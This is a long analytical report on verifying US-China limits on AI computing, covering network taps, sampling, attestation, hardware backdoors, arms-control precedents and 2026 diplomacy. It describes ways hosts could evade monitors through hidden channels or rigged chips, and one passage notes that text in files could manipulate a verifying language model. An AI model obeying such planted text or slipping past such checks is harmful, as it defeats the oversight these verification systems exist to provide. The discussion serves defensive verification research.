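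The layers that rely on people could also be ready first. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. For example, researchers still have to work out how network taps can show, from the data passing between chips, that a cluster ran only the declared program.

The intelligence layer relies on secret collection, while the rest of the scheme depends on consent. It includes hacking, which agreed reports are supposed to make less necessary. The main reason to keep this layer is that agreed devices cannot monitor undeclared data centers. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for attempts to evade the system and report them to the international body, much as they do with nuclear weapons.

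Intelligence is a poor substitute for the devices at declared sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that spies and hackers can discover important facts but are unlikely to get reliable, continuous access to the details of everything a rival's data centers compute. They see intelligence as a way to make false or incomplete declarations riskier. A satellite picture or an informer may lead inspectors to a hidden building, but an agency that gains access to a data center may lose it within months.

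### Single-purpose devices and a shared data center

Harack and colleagues assume, among other difficulties, that developers will be able to split the training of a large model among many small data centers and that a treaty may have to cover secret military uses of AI. They still conclude that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data centers verifiable.

The scheme begins with a commitment, a short string such as a hash that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Equipment in the host's data center would make commitments to the code, models and data in use. The host would later send the data in encrypted form to a neutral data center that the parties had built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the earlier commitments and test whether the work had followed the rules. The parties would receive only the results. The inspecting state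 could keep some of its tests secret so the host could not prepare a model to pass them.

The commitments could come from the confidential-computing features that some AI chips already have, or from new single-purpose devices in the network. The two methods could run at the same time, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's product would not defeat both.

The case for the network devices is that they would be simpler. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, and a new function in such chips would take years to spread. A network device can use older manufacturing methods, so rivals could make it together in an older factory or test it thoroughly afterward. Harack and colleagues think the devices might take only several months of concentrated work to design, build and install. They also say many questions remain about how difficult and expensive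 this would be at scale, so the estimate looks optimistic.

The neutral data center does not exist either, and choosing where to build it would be delicate. If it were in one of the rival countries, that country could seize it when the treaty broke down. The host would also have to send its most valuable secrets off-site, even if they were encrypted.

### Network taps without a trusted chip

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, proposes a plan meant to avoid both problems. The host's secrets would stay in its own data center, and neither side would have to trust a chip that the other had made. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

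Cankaya has good reason to be pessimistic about jointly trusted chips. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without changing its layout, by altering the distribution of trace elements in the silicon. The change would be very hard to detect, even with an electron microscope. Each side would therefore use its own computers, and the parts that both sides had to inspect would contain no circuits. One of these parts is the fiber splitter, two strands of glass fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. An inspector can examine it under a microscope.

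The process would run as follows.

1. A splitter copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. One copy goes to a tap that the inspecting state trusts, a simple device that nobody can reprogram. The tap hashes the traffic in batches.

2. The hashes go out over a second fiber, which also splits, so the host sees exactly what the inspecting state will see. The host hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.

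3. A rigged tap could still signal through the timing or color of its light. The host therefore turns the light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light, which it sends at times of its own choosing. Another splitter returns a copy to the tap, which can confirm that the host has not altered the hashes.

4. The host stores the traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it exactly, along with a list of what each batch contained.

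5. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random. The host feeds the matching traffic into a sealed environment inside its data center, where at least three sets of computers receive it. The host trusts one set, the inspecting state another and a third party the last. Each set checks the traffic against the hash, repeats the AI computation and judges whether it was allowed. A result leaves only if all of them agree.

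By default, the inspecting state would learn only that the chosen records had passed. If a record failed, the computers could identify it by its hash without revealing its contents.

Hashes give AI inspectors an advantage that the inspectors in Norway lacked. Nobody can hash a warhead, so a host can present a substitute. With a tap in place, the host cannot replace a record after the traffic has passed. The host could still send forbidden work through an untapped cable, so the plan depends on guards, cameras and wiring inspections.

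Repeating an AI computation takes powerful chips, and the inspecting state may have to use chips it does not trust. A small, secure computer would give such a chip the inputs but withhold the output the host claimed, so a rigged chip could not fake a match.

Many parts of this system are still missing. An active warden is a device that removes hidden messages from traffic. Engineers have built one on a programmable network switch, but not in the fixed circuits that a treaty would probably require. Cankaya also leaves open how to install the taps securely, how to power them and where to put the inspecting state's end of the connection.

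The sealed environment needs the strictest protection, because computers under the inspecting state's control would handle the host's secrets there. At the ordinary servers, the aim is to make secret AI work impractical by keeping hidden channels below thousands of bits per second, but in the sealed environment even a few leaked bits could matter. A rigged computer could leak one bit by disagreeing on purpose, as with the deliberate wrong answers in Desmedt's system, so the parties would have to limit unexplained disagreements.

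### Checking 300 records out of a million

Repeating all of a data center's work would take roughly a second data center, so the inspecting state can check a random sample instead. Suppose the host has committed to a million records and 1% of them are false, meaning that the traffic does not match the work the host claims to have done. If the inspecting state picks 300 records at random, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. It therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, as in the earlier example of tampered chips, and only those 300 records enter the sealed environment.

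If a share p of the records is false and the inspecting state checks n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If 1% of a billion records were false, 300 checks would still give a 95% chance of finding one.

If only 0.1% of the records are false, the same chance of detection takes about 3,000 checks. But a host that kept cheating at that rate and faced 300 new checks a day would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of escaping detection for 30 days.

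In a data center with 200,000 H100s, 2,000 chips do 1% of the computing. They could reach the strictest proposed training limit, 10²⁴ operations, in about two weeks. Daily sampling would very probably detect this in the first few days, but it would be unlikely to catch a single forbidden act. If one record in a million were false, 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

All these figures depend on assumptions that a real host would try to break. The taps must record all the traffic, because unrecorded traffic can't be sampled. The host must commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspecting state will choose, and the choice must be unpredictable. Each check must also detect any false record it examines. If the checks missed half of them, the chance of success with 300 checks would drop from 95% to 78%, and restoring it to 95% would take about 600 checks.

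A less obvious assumption is that 1% of the records represents 1% of the computing. During training, chips send most of their data to one another and relatively little outside, so a tap at the boundary might collect few records from a very large training run. Cankaya says that monitoring training would require either tapping the much faster internal connections or drawing the boundary around the whole cluster. The inspecting state would also need an independent estimate of how much work the chips could have done, to compare with the work recorded.

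Honest errors also cause false alarms. Suppose a hardware fault or a software bug makes one accurate record in 10,000 fail its check. With 300 checks a day, the inspecting state would get about 11 false alarms a year. The treaty would soon collapse if the state treated each one as cheating, but dismissing them all could let real cheating go unnoticed. The parties would therefore need to measure the normal error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate a failure.

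Sampling can deter cheating without catching every instance. Cankaya applies a principle from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught is greater than the expected gain. If a state stood to gain 10 units from cheating and lose 100 if caught, any chance of detection above 10% would be enough. Deterrence is weaker for a state that expects a secret model to give it a decisive lead, because it may not care about the penalty afterward.

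### Tests so far

Most recent tests concern whether a second computer can repeat an AI computation exactly. This is hard because computers round numbers, so the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, then adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers, and different chips and programs group them differently. A replay may therefore differ slightly from the original even when the host is honest, and a dishonest host could hide information in the difference.

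In 2026, Cankaya used a small language model, Qwen3 4B, to demonstrate software that can reproduce the exact rounding of the original run. The host has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment while a model is running. The software is a proof of concept and is not yet efficient. Verde, a system from 2025, instead fixed the order of the additions and got identical results from several kinds of Nvidia GPU.

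Other researchers accept small differences and calculate how much information a host could hide in them. Cankaya reports that one such analysis, from late 2025, lowered this limit by orders of magnitude compared with earlier methods.

An exact replay shows what a computer did, but someone still has to judge whether that was allowed. Researchers have tried giving part of this job to AI. In one demonstration, a version of Anthropic's Claude read measurements such as power use, memory use and temperature, and classified the machines as either training a model or running one. A 2026 protocol called Agentic Witnessing has a language model read private files and answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", much as the Norwegian and British box showed only colored lights. Its developers warn that text in the files could manipulate the model into giving the wrong answer.

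Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the sealed environment unnecessary. They are slow but may be fast enough for checking a sample of the work. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. The proofs would cover only one request in 1.6 million, but if all of them succeeded, the inspecting state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests had broken the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs. But these proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet made them reproduce the rounding that occurs when a large model runs on real AI chips.

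Work on the hardware is less advanced. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared types of network tap and run early experiments on filling a machine's memory with random data, which would show that no hidden program or model is left in it. These tests cover separate parts of the system. No one has built a prototype of the complete system yet, so no team of attackers has been able to try to defeat it.

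### Keeping reports apart from the off switch

Fiber taps suit a host that would let a device report on its servers but not shut them down. A tap gets a copy of the light, so the servers keep running even if the tap breaks or a rival takes control of it. Traffic has to pass through an active warden, however, so a fault there could cut the servers off.

Petrie and colleagues make enforcement optional. The parties could use the guarantee processor only for reports or also have it block forbidden work. The mechanism that erases a device's keys after tampering would be entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a hacker could make every chip in a data center unable to sign reports.

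This separation is incomplete. The same proposal suggests that the guarantee processor could block a chip whose owner had not installed a firmware update in, for example, the past three months. As with operating licenses, whoever approved the updates could then shut down a country's AI chips within three months by approving none. Aarne and Petrie see a related risk in letting one bloc design the guarantee processors for the other's chips, because it could add a deliberate flaw that let it restrict the other's computing. They would consider letting it design the enclosures.

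Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use. If the United States and China both had to agree before a chip could be shut down, neither could disable the other's chips in a crisis. But a country that cheated would also refuse to let its own chips be shut down, so shared control is better suited to stopping a third party, such as a terrorist group with stolen chips.

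The argument for automatic enforcement is that it acts quickly. If 2,000 chips can exceed a training limit in two weeks, a forbidden model may be finished before diplomats agree on what a report means. Petrie and colleagues add that threats of punishment may not deter terrorists, who may not care about being punished, or powerful states, which can withstand it.

However, a device that acts automatically will also act on its errors. At the error rate in the earlier example, a device that locked the chips after every failed check would shut down an honest data center 11 times a year, while one that only reported failures would lead to 11 inquiries.

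## Whether the distinction makes hardware-based arms control acceptable

Hardware checks without an off switch avoid one objection. Supporters of agreed reporting still have to explain why a state that expels spies would let its chips transmit information about themselves for a rival's benefit. Their argument has four premises.

1. States refuse checks that expose more than the agreement is worth to them.
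2. Attestation to an agreed verifier exposes less than covert monitoring.
3. The host can tell which of the two it is getting.
4. The result is strong enough to reassure the other side.

If all four are true, states that reject covert monitoring could accept attestation.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) provides the best support for the first premise. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, yet they seldom agree to do so. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, but those inspectors would also see where the state is weak.

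A deal must therefore give the inspecting state a good enough chance of catching a cheat (transparency). But what the state learns must not be so useful that it would do better to drop the deal and attack the host or build up its own forces (security). If no level of access meets both requirements, the two sides will not agree.

For example, suppose an AI treaty is worth 10 units more to each side than having no treaty. A host that cheats gains 30 units if nobody notices and nothing if the other side catches it, because the treaty then ends. If the chance of detection is q, cheating brings 30 × (1 − q) units on average. This is less than the 10 units from complying only if q is above two-thirds, so weaker checks would not deter the host.

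The inspecting state is also tempted to leave the treaty and use what it has learned. Suppose that the information would be worth E units to it if detection were perfect, and q × E units if each check had detection chance q. It will stay in the treaty only while q × E is less than 10.

| Type of access | Value of information at perfect detection (E) | Safe chance of detection | Is a deal possible? |
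|---|---|---|---|
| As broad as a hidden monitor's | 20 | Below 50% | No |
| Limited inspections | 12 | Below 83% | Yes, between 67% and 83% |
| Signed reports | 6 | Any | Yes, above 67% |

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if openness reveals nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat, because the host can open up completely. They show in an appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm. They suggest that a third party could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security by revealing only whether the host is complying. But they warn that a state may doubt the third party's impartiality or fear that a rival will infiltrate the third party, as the United States reportedly did with the inspectors in Iraq.

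Their historical cases fit the theory well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. But they could not agree to limit aircraft and armies. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so France wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how far its stocks of war material had run down. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers worried that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

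In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower ones. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Attestation follows the same idea of checking compliance without exposing other details.

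The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that arming the theory explains.

AI computing combines features of the interwar cases. A large data center is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but its chips, like the aircraft factories, can do permitted or forbidden work. The theory would therefore predict that rivals could count large sites without cooperation but would need access to check how they are used.

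The comparison also has a weakness, because Coe and Vaynman treat weapons mainly as a cost that both sides would be glad to avoid. They mention that the interwar powers could have made tanks easier to detect by banning all motor vehicles, and concede that their model leaves out the civilian value this would have destroyed. A limit on AI training would also destroy civilian value, because companies earn money from the models. An AI treaty may therefore be worth less to its members than a missile treaty, and they would tolerate less exposure for it.

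### When governments do not want a deal

Critics of the first premise can argue that exposure rarely decides a dispute. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) examine three disputes and conclude that the outcome often depended more on politics than on technical questions.

The first dispute began in the early 1980s, when the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars of this type only on the edge of a country, facing outward. The radar had little military value, but Washington demanded that Moscow dismantle it. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, and in 1987 let three members of the US Congress visit. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it in 1989, when he wanted to conclude START.

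The second case was arguably more serious, but the United States accepted it. In 2007, Russia tested an existing single-warhead missile with several warheads and declared it a new type. START required new types to be visibly different. The treaty's commission settled the matter by having Russia mark the launchers and attach a red box to the new missile's container. Russia could then deploy hundreds of warheads that the treaty would otherwise have prohibited.

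The third dispute ended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in August 2019. The United States told Russia in 2013 that it suspected a violation, but did not name the missile until late 2017 and never released its evidence. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the two sides had no agreed facts to discuss.

Podvig and Woolf's evidence qualifies the premise more than it refutes it. All three disputes arose under treaties that both sides had already signed, while the premise is about what states will sign. The facts also mattered in the Krasnoyarsk case, where both sides knew what the radar was and where it stood, which made it hard for Moscow to keep denying the violation. A record that both sides could check would have been useful in the missile dispute too, although Russia might still have refused to give up the missile.

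Other skeptics doubt that the two sides would even sign an agreement. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that no meaningful agreement is possible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* is less absolute. It accepts that proving compliance without helping spies is a problem, but says both sides must first be open to a deal.

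Hostility alone doesn't rule out a deal, since states have reached arms control agreements in tense times as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in the online security magazine War on the Rocks. Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty after a change of leaders or social unrest can make agreements possible, according to a summary by the New Books Network. But an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thought that the Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress in November 2026 left President Trump less room to deliver what he had promised China.

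Political will and exposure also affect each other. If the treaty in the illustration were worth only 3 units to the inspecting state, signed reports would be safe only if the chance of detection were below 50%, which is too low to deter the host. A change of government could therefore make an acceptable device unacceptable.

### What many small answers reveal

The second premise is that attestation exposes less than covert monitoring. This is clearly true of a single report, but a treaty might run for decades. Coe and Vaynman warn that even voluntary reports may let a rival infer things the host did not disclose.

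In the earlier example, the third-party verifier sent out three totals for a data center with 10,000 chips: how many had passed, failed or not responded. Three such totals can add up to 10,000 in about 50 million ways, so one report carries at most 26 bits of information. A year of daily reports carries up to about 9,300 bits. A rival could compare these reports with satellite pictures and the dates on which a company released its models. If thousands of chips stopped responding for a week before each large training run, the rival might learn to predict the next run.

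The danger is greater if the inspecting state can choose its questions. Suppose it can ask whether a training run exceeded any given size. By halving the range each time, it could find the right value among a million possibilities with 20 yes-or-no questions.

A treaty can limit this by fixing the questions in advance. The verifier could check the chips daily but publish a single yes or no every three months, or four bits a year. It would report immediately only if failures passed an agreed number, so the inspecting state would not wait three months to learn of serious cheating. A hidden monitor also gathers information year after year, but with no agreed limit.

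Attestation therefore exposes less than covert monitoring, but this does not make it acceptable, because it could still expose more than the treaty's benefits justify. The first two premises support the conclusion only if the exposure is small enough for those benefits to justify it.

A rival that receives reports will probably keep spying, so the host has to compare spying alone with spying plus reports. Reports might add little to what the rival knows about a huge commercial data center that satellites have already found, but the first report on a secret military cluster would reveal that it existed.

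Coe and Vaynman observe a similar division in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for thorough monitoring at civilian nuclear plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Inspections there could have helped the United States choose targets. An AI treaty could exempt military data centers for the same reason, but the other side would then worry about what was happening inside them.

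### Agreed reports and hidden functions

Taken literally, the third premise is false. Rigged signatures and sabotaged silicon are both possible, so a host can never be certain that a reporting device does only what its designers say. In the dispute over Nvidia's H20, a government voiced this suspicion without public evidence of a backdoor. Publishing the design does not fully solve the problem because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, experts may miss a subtle weakness. They mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened DES, an old American encryption standard.

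A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. The host may be able to make a hidden function hard to install, hard to aim, and damaging to the rival if discovered.

The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory, offers a precedent for the first of these. According to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, the planes could carry only certified sensors with a set resolution, and the observed country could inspect a plane before the flight or insist on providing its own. But a camera is much easier to examine than a chip, and the treaty did not survive the decline in relations between Washington and Moscow. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists it among the abandoned agreements.

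Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each customer a random mix of devices, so that a hidden function is hard to aim at a particular customer. Suppose a saboteur has rigged 1,000 devices out of a million. If the saboteur could choose where they went, all 1,000 might end up in one rival data center. With random assignment, a center that bought 10,000 devices would get about ten rigged ones.

The treaty itself could make the consequences worse for a state caught hiding something in the device. If the treaty listed every transmission allowed to leave the building, any other would be a breach, and the host could show the device to other governments. A state that valued the treaty would have to weigh that risk before hiding anything.

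A country that runs its AI on a rival's chips already risks a backdoor, so the treaty would not create that risk, but it could make an existing backdoor more useful. In a data center with no outside connection, a hidden function cannot easily send out the data it collects, and regular reports would give it a way to do so. The host would need to control those reports, as in the proposals where it holds the messages, rounds their values and relays them.

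The inspecting state has its own reason to fear hidden functions. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a country helping to develop the equipment could insert a "verification backdoor" that would let it pretend to comply. They suggest developing the equipment in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

### Chips that never report

The fourth premise is the hardest for attestation to meet, because a chip outside the system sends no reports. Aarne and Petrie describe how someone could avoid the checks by secretly manufacturing chips without the reporting device or by stockpiling older chips that never had one.

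Export controls would make this worse. A Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia chips would have to register them, which would amount to admitting how it got them. The US government could then use the register to trace the smugglers. By the estimate cited earlier, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in two years. If these were all equivalent to H100s and worked together, they could exceed even the loosest proposed training limit, 10²⁷ operations, in about two months. They probably belong to many owners, but a treaty that ignored them would leave a large gap. The two governments might have to agree not to punish anyone for chips declared by a certain date.

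A treaty that covered only data centers in the United States and China would miss chips located in other countries and used remotely. The Business Times' *The tough AI questions looming over the Trump-Xi summit* reports that a White House official accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. The Chinese government rejected the accusation.

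In the same illustration, suppose that signed reports give a 95% chance of catching a violation at a registered site, but satellites and spies have only a 50% chance of finding a hidden one. A cheater would use the hidden site, because a 50% chance of being caught is too low to deter it. Improving the reports from 95% to 99% would make no difference, but raising the chance of finding hidden sites to 70% would make the treaty workable.

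Attestation can still make intelligence agencies' work easier. Without reports, they would have to find out what every large data center was computing. If the registered sites reported reliably, the agencies would only have to look for unregistered ones. Podvig and Woolf likewise consider a state's own satellites and sensors essential to nuclear treaties, although cooperative checks can also build trust. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would remain available, but think this would probably not prevent control of the most powerful models.

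The fourth premise therefore holds only if states keep monitoring each other by their own means. Some of that monitoring will be covert, so attestation could reduce, but would not eliminate, the need for spying inside data centers.

### One side designs the chips

Equal inspection rights would affect the United States and China differently, because American companies design most leading AI chips and the US government controls who may buy them. CNA reports that the US government tightened those controls again on November 16, 2026, days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

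In the same week, the United States and nine partners announced an agreement to protect their AI supply chains, in part by cooperating against smuggling. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in the field, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

A limit on AI training might require the United States to give up some of its lead and China to accept staying behind. Trump argued for keeping that lead after a summit with President Xi Jinping in September 2026. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

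Exposure would be unequal too. Reports from American data centers might show how the leading companies organize their training, while those from Chinese data centers might show how few good chips the country has. China could want to hide that for the same reason that Britain once hid its empty stores. If China believed that it was getting weaker hardware and revealing more, a promise of identical reports from both sides would not satisfy it.

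The United States and China also have company secrets to protect. The US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies of copying American models by training their own on those models' answers, a technique called distillation. China says the accusations are unfounded. The Business Times notes that a compromise would require the two governments to agree on what counts as improper copying and how to gather evidence.

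Company secrets are harder to protect than Coe and Vaynman's model suggests. The model covers information that would help in a war or an arms race, so the inspecting state can use it only by giving up the treaty. But an inspecting state that steals a training method can use it immediately and stay in the treaty. The fear of losing the treaty may therefore protect an AI company less than it protects a missile base.

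Neither China nor the United States has yet given even domestic independent evaluators the kind of access that some proposals would give foreign inspectors. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such a role in the United States, but it is not law there either.

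### What Washington and Beijing have said

The 2026 talks between the United States and China were about warning each other of dangers, not about verification. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). A Fudan University (2026) commentary called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Other Chinese commentators were more suspicious. They said the United States wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway (Asia Times, 2026).

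On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel at their summit in Washington later that week, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" suggests the technology is fake. The dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position.

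On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. By mid-November, the incident channel was still not working, and VOA reported that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

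Even a working channel would differ greatly from attestation, because each government would decide what to report, and the other could not tell whether silence meant that nothing had happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. He thought the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

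Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said more broadly that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. CNA found no mention of AI chips in China's account of the meeting.

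*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Neither has published any terms for verifying it. Attestation would be poorly suited to this, because a chip can report which firmware it runs but not whether an officer approved a strike or had enough time to consider it. A limit on the number of chips in a data center or the size of a training run would be much easier to check, but neither government has announced that it is discussing one.

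### Research that rivals could share

Experts from both countries are working on verification ahead of their governments. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), on the possibilities and limits of cooperation in this field. They argue that verification could give each country more confidence that the other is keeping shared safety commitments.

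Bucknall and colleagues had already asked which kinds of safety research the two countries could safely do together. They judged four areas of research against four risks: that the work would advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

The researchers rated verification methods and shared protocols, such as common standards for reporting incidents, most favorably. A method for proving how much computing a training run used does little to improve the model, and a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure and joint testing of models were more difficult. A rival could use shared computers to build harmful systems, and the techniques that bring out a model's most dangerous abilities can also help to improve it. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, and they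 do not rule out cooperation in the two harder areas.

By this assessment, the governments chose a relatively difficult subject when they planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, though general advice on good practice would be safer to share than the tests themselves. Cooperation on verification research has a Cold War precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests. This work helped them make progress on arms control agreements.

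Joint research would still have some of the problems it was meant to solve. Bucknall and colleagues note that designing checks for AI chips could require detailed knowledge of existing hardware, which either country might refuse to share. They suggest that devices independent of the chip's internal design could avoid some of this difficulty. American and Chinese engineers could test a network tap or a tamper-resistant enclosure together without either side handing over the plans for its best chips.
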